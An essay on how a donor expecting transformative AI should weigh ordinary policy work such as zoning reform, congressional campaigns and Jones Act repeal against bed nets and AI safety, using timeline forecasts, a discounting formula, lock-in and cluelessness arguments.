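# Preparing for Transformative AI Through Ordinary Policy: Housing, Immigration, Election Campaigns and Their Alternatives

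## Why expecting transformative AI changes the value of ordinary policy work

Some people who expect artificial intelligence to remake the economy within a decade or so still give money and time to ordinary policy work on housing, immigration, elections and better-run government. Others with the same expectation think this is a mistake, because the results will come too late or have too little to do with AI. A donor in late 2026 who believes transformative AI may arrive within ten years might be choosing among four options. She could fund a campaign to relax a city's zoning rules, which limit what owners may build on their land, or back a candidate for Congress. She could also buy bed nets that protect children from malaria, or pay for AI safety research, which tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing things nobody intended. She wants to know how much her belief about AI should change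 where she gives.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on effects, so even an extremely capable system may not qualify. Software that ran most research, design and management with hardly any people, and so multiplied economic growth, would be transformative. The AI of 2026 has not yet had effects that large. Benjamin Todd (2026) grants in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that no large effects on GDP or employment have appeared, even though AI seems to have solved a famous open problem in mathematics that researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect it to solve until about 2054.

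The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and people make the main decisions about its control, its safety and who gets the gains. These would include votes in Congress on whether a company may release a dangerous model and on how to tax an economy in which software does most of the work.

A person's timelines are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. The donor might see a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2050. One can convert such numbers into an arrival rate, the probability per year that transformative AI arrives if it hasn't already. At a constant rate, a 50% chance within ten years is about 7% a year.

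Direct preparation is work aimed at AI itself, such as drafting AI law. Of the donor's four options, only the safety research is plainly direct. Indirect preparation is work on something other than AI that someone expects to improve the transition or its results. Helping a level-headed candidate win a seat because a crisis over AI may reach Congress during her term is indirect preparation, though backing her is closer to direct preparation if her main promise is a bill on AI. Zoning reform counts as preparation only if the donor has some account of how housing affects the transition. Many people fund it for a different good reason, which is that rents are high.

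The options also differ in how soon they help and for how long. Bed nets are a fast intervention, one whose benefit comes almost at once and then ends. A net protects children as soon as a family hangs it and wears out within a few years. Zoning reform is a slow intervention, one whose benefit starts late or spreads over many years. The campaign may need years to change the law. Builders then need permits, loans and workers before they can finish new homes, which hold rents down for decades.

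A donor who expects the world to continue much as before can treat the slowness of housing reform as a modest drawback and add up forty years of lower rents. If she expects transformative AI to arrive during those forty years, she has to estimate how much of the benefit would come before it arrives and how it would affect the rest.

### The next dollar

To choose between causes, she needs to compare the marginal value of supporting each one, which is the good that the next dollar or hour does, given what others already do. AI could remake or end civilisation, so it may well matter more than rents in one city, but that does not tell her where to send the money.

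The value of giving more money to a cause depends on how much progress the money would make, as well as on how important the cause is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that solving AI safety would be worth a hundred times as much as ending a country's housing shortage. Suppose also that another $1 million would bring the safety problem one part in a million closer to a solution, or the housing problem one part in 5,000 closer. The money would then do twice as much good if spent on housing. If the housing figure were one part in 20,000 instead, the money would do twice as much good if spent on safety.

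Real causes differ in how much an extra dollar achieves, for fairly mundane reasons. A popular cause may have already funded its best projects, so a new grant goes to a weaker one. It may also be short of trained people rather than money, in which case more money mostly raises salaries. A small campaign may need only one more organiser to win. If another donor is about to fund a safety lab anyway, a gift to the lab in effect funds whatever that donor does with the money instead. The same reasoning applies to time. A lawyer with fifteen years in land-use law can probably do more this week for zoning than for the study of neural networks, though that is little guide to where she should be working in five years.

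Other things equal, a safety project that helps only if transformative AI arrives within ten years is worth about twice as much to a donor who puts the chance of that at 40% as to one who puts it at 20%. But if everyone comes to expect transformative AI sooner, more donors turn to AI safety, and each of their dollars may add less. Timelines alone therefore don't settle whether a donor should favour direct preparation or housing.

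### How soon, and how soon until what

Published timelines disagree partly because they predict different events. The blogger Zvi distinguishes four dates in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026): when somebody builds a system with given capabilities, when AI takes over AI research, when AI has some impact in the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out. The donor needs more than one of these dates, because the value of new homes depends on when the economy changes, while the value of a good member of Congress depends on how long Congress still has something to decide. That period could end before the economy looks any different.

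The most aggressive of the well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group forecasts a series of milestones. The first one relevant here is the automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. After that comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

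A second body of forecasts comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

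The forecasting site Metaculus has run the public question *When will the first general AI system be devised* since 2020, and the site Longterm Wiki holds a more recent copy. The criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats for a parallel market, include reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges actively try to identify the machine. This test measures a system's abilities, regardless of the state of the economy.

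| Forecast | Event | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Group later called its earlier conditions unclear | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
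| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Experts: median 2050, 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065; superforecasters: median 2047 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | First general AI system, publicly announced | None | Median July 2032; middle half from November 2027 to December 2041 |
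| Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus question, March 2026 | Same | None | September 2032 |

Both forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures numbers assume that no government slows AI development, so a slowdown in 2027 would not prove them wrong. The panel's 2050 date assumes that the event happens this century. Adjusting for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

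In August the AI Futures Project described a simple model that shows how a date like "mid-2028" comes about. Kokotajlo's median guesses for its three inputs were that AI already made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which alone would bring the date forward by half a year. Kokotajlo suspected that the staff overestimated their own gains, and he gave weight to colleagues who thought the doubling was slower.

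By November the group had revised its forecasts again, by much more. The largest cause was a report released on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

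A result that surprising either shows that the model was wrong or gives some reason to doubt the measurement. The group suspects its model but could not confidently say which part had failed. Outsiders cannot properly check the measurement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Days later, OpenAI published richer data about itself and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. Zvi thinks the November update was in the right direction but too large. He puts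 the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

The panel's 2050 date is still not a safe default. Its members answered six months before the METR report, and they have tended to underestimate progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Those leaders have been moving their dates closer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, spoke of human-level AI arriving in five to ten years in December 2025 and in 2028 or 2029 by October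 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also said that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention.

Even a perfect forecast of when the automated coder will arrive would not fully answer the donor's question. An AI company could stop needing programmers while hospitals, courts and building sites ran much as they do now. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), Dean Ball guessed that transformative systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035. He expects AI to speed up drug discovery years before patients notice, because new drugs will pile up at the regulator, and he expects lawsuits to go no faster in 2030 than they do today. Zvi, however, thinks that an AI able to take over AI research would soon build one able to do nearly everything else. The length of the gap between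 automated coding and these wider changes is one of the main disagreements among people with short timelines, and the milestone dates cannot settle it.

One question in the panel survey comes closer to transformative AI as defined here. The institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. Experts gave on average a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture, and 11% to the level above that, which the scale compares with the rise of humans. The scale's examples do not include the industrial revolution, so the experts' chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 35% if it belongs with agriculture, or 70% if the level of electricity is enough. The lower figure seems the better fit, since electricity was only one part of industrialisation. Even 35% is well above the panel's chance of AGI by 2039, which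 is roughly 20%. Either the panelists think AI could transform society without beating strong professionals at every desk job, or their answers are somewhat inconsistent.

A cautious panel and an alarmed research group could both accept the donor's view that transformative AI "may arrive within ten years", while disagreeing about nearly everything else. She would be unwise to choose a project that only makes sense if transformative AI arrives in 2027, or only if it arrives no earlier than 2050.

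### Three ways ordinary policy could matter

Ordinary policy can benefit people before the transition. If the zoning campaign wins in 2027 and builders finish some homes by 2030, tenants will have lower rent from then until the transition. Later developments in AI can't undo that benefit, or the benefit to a child who avoids malaria this winter.

The reform may also keep doing good after the transition, if people still want to live in that city when AI runs much of the economy. But the zoning change would stop mattering if machines built houses cheaply enough in enough pleasant places, or if the transition went so badly that no one survived. The retained share is the fraction of an action's ordinary yearly benefit that continues after transformative AI, averaged over good and bad outcomes like these.

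A policy can also change how the transition itself goes, and the value an action has for that reason is its transition effect. The donor's candidate might hold a deciding vote on who may train the most powerful systems, or on how a country shares the income they generate. Such votes could matter more than most if the transition ends in lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power, becomes very hard to change. A single action can work in more than one of these ways. The same candidate could vote for malaria aid in her first year, for a housing law that leads to homes that stand for a century, and for or against a bill on AI.

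## How to value a benefit that may arrive after transformative AI

To compare the zoning campaign with the bed nets, the donor has to put these three kinds of value into the same units. A short formula can then add them up and show which guesses her choice depends on.

### Building the formula

She starts with b(t), the yearly benefit an action would bring t years from now if transformative AI never came. It should include only what the action adds. If the city would have relaxed its zoning in 2034 anyway, a campaign that wins in 2030 brings the change forward by four years, and she shouldn't credit it with every home that builders finish after that.

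A later benefit is worth less than the same benefit now, because money in hand could earn interest and a recession or a lawsuit can end any plan. An ordinary discount rate, δ, accounts for both. An analyst multiplies a benefit t years away by e^(−δt), which at 3% a year is 0.74 after ten years and 0.47 after twenty-five.

Next she allows for AI. Let S(t) be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year t. If the arrival rate is constant at h, then S(t) = e^(−ht). At 10% a year, S is 0.61 after five years and 0.08 after twenty-five. In the worlds where transformative AI has arrived, the action keeps only its retained share, r, of the yearly benefit. The expected benefit in year t is therefore b(t) multiplied by S(t) + (1 − S(t))r. Adding up all the years, and then adding the transition effect, T, gives the value of the action:

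V = ∫ e^(−δt) b(t) [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) r] dt + T

If r is 0, the arrival rate is added to the discount rate, so a 3% discount rate and a 10% arrival rate give a combined rate of 13%. If r is 1, the arrival of AI doesn't change the integral, and her timelines matter only through T.

People get the retained share, r, wrong by picturing only one future. Suppose someone assigns a 15% probability to a catastrophe after which the reform helps nobody, 60% to abundance so great that the reform does only 5% of the good it used to do, and 25% to a world in which it still does half. Then r is 0.155, of which 0.125 comes from the last and least dramatic future. r can also exceed 1, because some reforms might do more good after transformative AI than before. For example, a law that distributes income from capital might help more once few people can earn a wage.

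The formula ignores that AI may change b(t) well before it counts as transformative, and that transformative AI won't arrive on a single day. The arrival rate should be the rate for whatever event would end the benefit, so a forecast of when the automated coder will arrive probably gives too high a rate for new homes.

### A fast action and a slow one

Suppose a fast action yields 5 units of good now. A slow action yields nothing for five years, then 1 unit a year from year 5 to year 25. The discount rate is 3%, and for now r and T are both zero for the slow action.

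| Arrival rate | Median arrival | Value of fast action | Value of slow action | Retained share at which slow equals fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 5 | 12.9 | – |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 5 | 8.6 | Slow already ahead |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 5 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 5 | 1.4 | 0.31 |

Without transformative AI, the slow action is worth about two and a half times as much as the fast one. At an arrival rate of 10%, it is worth three-quarters as much as the fast one, partly because there is a 39% chance that transformative AI arrives before the slow action has helped anyone. At a rate of 20%, that chance is 63%.

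The two actions have equal value at an arrival rate of about 7.4% a year, or a median arrival a little over nine years away. The donor puts even odds on arrival by the end of 2036, which gives the slow action a value of about 5.3. The two actions are therefore nearly tied for her, and she should expect sensible people with slightly different numbers to disagree with her.

Published forecasts fall well above and below her estimate. The expert panel's forecast works out at about 2% a year, which would leave the slow action worth nearly 10, and the Metaculus median at about 12%, which would leave it worth 3. Both forecasts are for AGI, and its economic effects may come later. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Companies can miss targets, but even odds on ten years is not an eccentric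 estimate.

A modest retained share can reverse the result. At a 10% arrival rate, the slow action catches up once r reaches about 0.14, so the invented average of 0.155 above puts it slightly ahead. If the donor moved five percentage points of probability from the future where the reform still does half its old good to the future of abundance, r would fall to about 0.13 and the fast action would be ahead again. Nobody can defend a five-point difference in a guess like that, so when the two actions come out this close, she should treat them as tied on the integral.

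She can also go wrong by settling on one arrival rate too early. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 3% or 20%. At the average rate, 11.5%, the slow action is worth about 3.2. But it is worth 8.6 at 3% and 1.4 at 20%, so its expected value is 5.0. Averaging the rates therefore understates its value by more than a third. The slow action does most of its good if AI takes a long time to arrive, so she should count that case at its full probability.

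In real forecasts, the rate at which AI is expected to arrive often falls over time. Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder implies a rate of around 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year after that. The later rate is lower because if AI hasn't arrived by then, it is probably harder to build than people thought.

### A funder who spends over many years

A foundation also has to decide how much to spend each year. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Tristan Cook modeled this decision for funders of global health or animal welfare. He used optimal control, the branch of mathematics for planning a series of decisions over time.

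The funder's money earns interest until she spends it. Spending on fast interventions, such as pain relief, does good only in that year. Spending on slow ones, such as education or an animal welfare law, adds to a stock of past projects that produces benefits every year but gradually shrinks as their effects fade. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. In the model, the benefits of slow projects stop when AGI arrives because by then, Cook suggests, everyone may be either living in plenty or dead. In the terms used here, he sets r and T to zero. The model also includes a discount rate for other risks and a chance that the funder gets one year's warning of AGI, in which case she spends everything she has left on fast interventions.

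In Cook's first example, the chance of AGI is 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2061. The best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run, ignoring AI and discounting. Money grows at 5% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a year's warning. The best plan already puts some money into fast interventions, partly because of AI and partly because the funder has used up the most promising slow projects. The second example changes only the timelines, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, which raises spending on fast interventions in the best plan. Cook meant the 2030 median as the short case, but the Metaculus forecast is now closer to 2030 than to 2040.

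The model mainly adds diminishing returns to the table above. In the table, one action is better than the other, but with diminishing returns a large funder would split her money between them and shift the split as her timelines changed. Cook therefore recommends only a marginal move towards fast interventions. He also warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs and not very robust, and that he made it "for illustration rather than decision making". To make the problem solvable, he cut the timelines off at a finite date and rescaled them, which creates an artificial jump in the probabilities. He called his treatment of the discount rate slapdash. The model also assumes that opportunities for doing good never change, though a real funder who waited ten years might find that someone else had funded the best ones.

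One reader of the post had a more basic objection, doubting that many such funders think AGI likely enough this century to affect their calculations. The reader also found it close to parody that a funder convinced AGI was imminent would rush to spend on quick welfare gains instead of trying to influence what was about to happen. Cook largely conceded the point, but he expected his idea to seem less odd as AGI came closer, and he thought these causes worthwhile in their own right.

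The objection holds against a funder who can spend on anything and believes her money could make some difference to AI. It has less force against a health foundation whose charter rules out AI work, or against someone who has looked for useful AI projects and found none that need more money. Its force depends on whether the funder's money could usefully affect the transition to transformative AI, which Cook's model leaves out.

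### A small transition effect can outweigh the rest

The donor can estimate T by multiplying together the chance that the action's effect lasts until the transition, the chance that it then changes a decision, and the value of that change.

Shorter timelines can raise or lower the first of these numbers. Suppose the effect begins in year 5 and after that has a 10% chance per year of disappearing, because the people involved move on or a later government reverses it. The chance that it is in place when transformative AI arrives is about 20% if AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, 30% if that yearly chance is 10%, and 25% if it is 20%. The middle rate gives the highest figure because the effect may have faded if AI arrives late and may not have begun if AI arrives very soon.

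Let one unit be 100 years of healthy life. At a 10% arrival rate, the slow action is worth 1.3 units less than the fast one, or 130 healthy years. The slow action's effect has a 30% chance of lasting. Suppose that, if it lasts, it has a one in 100,000 chance of improving an important decision about AI. To close the gap, the better decision would have to be worth about 42 million healthy years, or about two healthy days for each of the eight billion people alive.

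A decision about the control of very powerful AI could easily be worth more than two days per person. If it were worth a healthy year for everyone alive, T would be about 240 units, which discounting would reduce by roughly a quarter. Everything in the table would be trivial by comparison, including the difference between a 3% and a 20% arrival rate.

However, if the chance of changing the decision were one in a billion, T would be about 0.02 units and she could ignore it. Nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a billion. For b(t) she can look at what earlier reforms achieved, and AI forecasters have at least some track record. The retained share r is a guess, but for most actions it lies between 0 and 1, which limits the error. In the example at 10%, moving r from 0 to 1 raises the slow action's value from 3.7 to 12.9. A careless guess about T can be wrong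 by a factor of ten thousand, and there are no past transitions to check it against. T is also the easiest term for someone already committed to a cause to bias toward the result she wants.

A partial check on this is to compare the slow action with direct preparation, which aims at the same decisions. She should do so if a large T is her reason for preferring the slow action to bed nets. The enormous value of a better decision then cancels out, and the better action is the one more likely to change the decision per dollar. Work on something other than AI can win that comparison, for instance if the direct work has more money than it can use, but someone has to make the case. Arguing that AI matters so much that even a tiny effect is worth having isn't enough, because that would support every project with any link to AI.

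### Events that cancel an effect

Philosophers have studied how long effects last, mostly over far longer periods. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) examines longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. This figure uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of roughly $3,000 per life saved and assumes 30 healthy years per life. The second is research that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction, for example from engineered diseases. Tarsney assumes that this research has no near-term benefit, to make the case for longtermism harder.

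The research aims to leave the world in a better state that then persists. Tarsney's central idea is that later events, which he calls exogenous nullifying events, can cancel the difference the research made. Some destroy the better state, as when humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one. Others produce the better state anyway, as when a new intelligent species evolves to replace an extinct humanity. Both kinds of event can also cancel the effect of a zoning campaign. A new council might restore the old rules, or a state law might override local zoning everywhere, so that the city would have had its reform without the campaign.

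Tarsney writes the value of the long-run option as

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−kt) dt

where p is the amount by which the money raises the chance of the better state, v(t) is how much better that state is per year, and k is the yearly rate of nullifying events. (He calls this rate r, a letter already in use here.) The factor e^(−kt) is the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the difference. It has the same form as S(t), and for a reform with no retained share, transformative AI simply is a nullifying event.

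His estimate of p is deliberately very low. He reasons that if all of humanity worked for a thousand years on nothing but survival, it could surely raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he puts p at 2 in 100 trillion.

If humanity stays on Earth and v is constant, the integral is roughly v/k, and the research beats public health only if nullifying events come less often than about once in 80 million years. If humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the value at stake keeps growing, and the research beats public health as long as nullifying events come less often than about once in 7,400 years. The threshold is much lower with less pessimistic inputs. If p is one in ten billion and civilisation in the solar system becomes a hundred times as valuable as it is today, the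 research beats public health even without space settlement, provided k is below 0.6% a year, or about one nullifying event in 170 years.

Tarsney doesn't think anyone should pick a single value for k. A small probability of a very low k is enough to put the research ahead, because the benefit in that case is so vast. He thinks the case for longtermism is fairly robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but he is uneasy that, on some reasonable views of the world, it depends on minute probabilities of astronomical benefits. The donor's T can depend on them too. She can check by asking whether T would still be large if she ignored every outcome with less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance.

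His figures don't apply to the 2030s, because his model only begins a thousand years from now, but one of his conclusions is relevant to ordinary policy. He suspects that reforms of institutions and values have a higher k than work to prevent extinction, since later generations can undo such reforms fairly easily, or achieve them later if we fail now. If he is right, people who value a reform mainly for its distant effects should expect those effects to be less secure than the effects of work to prevent extinction.

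### Why lock-in points the other way

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI might nearly end nullifying events. The philosopher William MacAskill retells and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Past rulers couldn't control the future permanently, because they died and their successors wanted other things. If one country or coalition held overwhelming power after AGI and wanted to make a constitution permanent, it could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AGI authority over armies and police made up of AI systems and robots. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident destroyed them all. As later systems learned and changed, it could reload the original and have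 it check whether they still served the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on judges to interpret them.

Lock-in could happen without a world government. A country could lock in features of its own society, or two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforce, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. MacAskill adds other routes, including rulers who never age and new generations, human or artificial, with values chosen by their makers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a feature of the long-run future going from notably uncertain to much less uncertain, so other features could still change.

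The argument makes lock-in look possible but is much less help in judging how likely it is. Someone would need the power to do it, the wish to make it last, and a way to give an AI a goal that it reliably keeps, which nobody yet knows how to do. MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks only one scenario comes close to producing lock-in, in which a single AI very rapidly outgrows all its rivals, and he has long doubted that scenario. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That matters little to the donor, because a bad regime would do great harm even if it lasted only a thousand years. Hanson's doubt about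 the scenario matters more, although the treaty route doesn't seem to need a single winner.

Tarsney's model is a reason to lower both r and T in the donor's formula, while the lock-in argument is a reason to raise them. In Tarsney's model, later events can cancel what people achieve, and the more often this happens, the lower both numbers should be. A reform may not survive the upheaval of the transition, and even if it helps to produce a wise decision about AI, a later government may reverse that decision. With lock-in, a reform that is part of the order that becomes fixed could keep its yearly benefit for a very long time, and a better decision at the right moment might never need defending again.

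Both ideas can also be true at different times. Nullifying events might be common before and during the transition and rare afterwards. Most ordinary reforms would then have a low retained share, but the few that affected who held power as the transition ended would have an unusually large T. In that case, lock-in would raise the value of a typical zoning law only if she had some reason to think that the law changes what gets locked in.

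How much value lock-in adds also depends on the discount rate. Suppose a better decision is worth a fixed amount each year for as long as it lasts. If nullifying events occur at a rate of 5% a year, the decision is worth 20 years of that amount. If lock-in cuts the rate to 0.1%, it is worth 1,000 years. Adding a 3% discount rate reduces these figures to about 12 and 32, so lock-in multiplies the decision's value by less than three instead of by fifty. If her 3% stands for interest and everyday risks, she has little reason to apply it to people living under a locked-in regime 200 years from now. If it also expresses a preference for good that comes sooner, it does apply, and most of the extra importance of lock-in disappears.

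### Not knowing the sign

So far the donor has known that T is positive, but in practice she often doesn't. A reform that makes her country richer may fund better safety research, or it may fund a faster race to build dangerous systems. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't even tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad.

Any action changes who meets whom and so, eventually, who is born, but such accidents are as likely to help as to harm, so they cancel in expectation. Cluelessness is a problem when there are real reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presents a version he calls the unawareness argument and asks for critiques of it. On his view, the donor can't assign a single non-arbitrary expected value to effects of this second kind. The donor's estimate of T might then be a range from −240 to +240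 units, with no point inside it better supported than the others.

If T were exactly zero, one extra unit of benefit before the transition would make the reform worth doing. But if T could lie anywhere between −240 and +240, one more unit hardly seems to matter, and she can no longer use the table of fast and slow actions to decide what to do.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism*, argues that any action has so many possible consequences that nobody can justifiably expect it to do non-negligible good a billion years from now. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad. If they are right, a reformer who has never thought about AI shouldn't assume that her effect on it is neutral. Their argument applies less to actions chosen for their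 expected effect on the AI transition, because that effect isn't accidental. Kruus (2025), in the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, finds that if we are deeply ignorant of whether the long-term future is good on balance, some global health charities become more cost-effective than preventing extinction. This is a bigger problem for work that is valuable because it helps prevent extinction than for work that would improve the future if there is one.

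I think the best reply is that T doesn't have to depend on the distant future. In the worked example, the slow action is worth as much as the fast one if a better decision about AI gives each person already alive two extra healthy days.

The people who will make that decision may already be in office or running for it, and she can look up how they have voted and whom they listen to. This evidence can be wrong, but it gives her some reason to expect the effect to be good rather than bad, or the reverse. She doesn't need to consider the next billion years or whether humanity's whole future is good on balance.

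The reply works much better for actions whose path to the decision is short enough to inspect. If the path runs from zoning to rents, from rents to growth, from growth to politics and from politics to AI, each step could go either way, and she has no idea whether the overall effect is positive or negative. The sensible course is to leave T out for such an action and ask whether its benefits before the transition, plus any retained share, are enough to justify it.

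She also needs a reason to leave T out, because the neglected effects might be far larger than the ones she counts. Her reason is that she can't use them to judge any of her options, including bed nets. A child who survives malaria will also affect the world in ways nobody can foresee, so cluelessness by itself doesn't favour the fast action. Tarsney quotes G. E. Moore, who observed in 1903 that people generally think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good within a few years, months or days.

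She also can't reject every long-run judgement except the ones behind AI safety. As MacAskill points out, an AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long term is judging that civilisation to be worse than ours. She can avoid that judgement by counting only the people alive today, whom a takeover might kill, but then she also has to value zoning reform and the candidate for Congress by their effects on those same people.

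## Improving government in general

Some donors fund reforms that make government work better in general because they expect transformative AI soon, and the same legislators and officials will have to deal with it. The reforms may concern unrelated subjects, such as shipping or environmental reviews. If these donors are right, such reforms help with the transition to transformative AI on top of their ordinary benefits. Two organisations make this case publicly, a tiny one and one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

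### A shipping law

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz founded the think tank Balsa Research to find large policy mistakes that few people were seriously trying to fix. His *Balsa Update and General Thank You* (2023) named the Jones Act as Balsa's first target. The 1920 law lets ships carry goods between two US ports only if they are American-built, -owned, -flagged and -crewed. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he said that such ships cost so much to build and run that almost no cargo crosses open ocean between US ports. Houston's liquefied gas can't go to Boston, so it goes to Europe and Boston imports gas from abroad.

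Balsa plans to commission studies that a congressional office would find credible, work out how to compensate the unions that would lose from repeal, and draft a bill. It plans to turn to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and housing later. NEPA makes builders document a project's environmental effects, and opponents can delay the project for years by suing over gaps in the documents. Mowshowitz would replace NEPA with an independent cost-benefit analysis, followed by a vote of the main stakeholders.

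The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found it "a little bit quixotic" to work on shipping while thinking that AI might well kill everyone. Mowshowitz replied that the reforms are worth having anyway and that AI may turn out slower than he expects. But his main reason was that people who have no hope for the future won't fight for it, and that someone who can't afford a house or a family will dismiss a warning about AI because they have bigger things to worry about. He also thought that people who warn about AI would get a better hearing if they had visibly helped with ordinary problems. He said that the economist Tyler Cowen sees AI as our only hope because so many restrictions hold back the rest of the economy, and he argued that it would be easier to go slowly on AI if everything else were going well.

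The argument from hope applies much better to housing than to shipping. Mowshowitz estimated that tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year in economic activity were at stake in his projects. A gain of $30 billion is about $90 per American, spread over the prices of many goods, which seems very unlikely to give anyone more patience for arguments about AI. Prosperity also doesn't reliably make people cautious. The executives of AI companies are wealthy, and several of them are building AI while saying it could be catastrophic. The point about Cowen is more plausible for shipping, since it depends on persuading a few influential people that growth is possible without AI, but repealing one law would be modest evidence of that.

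The ordinary benefits might justify the work anyway. Suppose repeal would be worth $10 billion a year from year 5 to year 25. At a 10% arrival rate, with a 3% discount rate and no retained share, the formula values this at 3.7 years of benefit, or $37 billion. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that he expected Balsa to beat a standard of $1,000 of economic activity per dollar spent. Spending $1 million would meet that standard if it raised the chance of repeal by 2.7 percentage points. If repeal were worth $100 billion a year, about a quarter of a point would be enough. The standard is also sensible for the donor, who needs roughly that return to match the public health programmes in Tarsney's comparison if she thinks $100,000 of extra American income is worth a year of healthy life.

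She can't yet tell from Balsa's record which of these probabilities is realistic. According to Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025), Balsa spent about $143,000 in 2025 and had two part-time staff. It spent much of the year on an unplanned fight after the US Trade Representative proposed fees on Chinese-built ships and a rule that would have put Jones Act-like restrictions on up to 20% of American maritime exports. Industry lobbied against the fees. Balsa opposed the export rule in a written comment and at a public hearing, and the government dropped nearly all of that rule. Balsa claims part of the credit, but nobody outside the organization seems to have checked this. If the claim is even partly true, Balsa got a remarkable return on a small budget.

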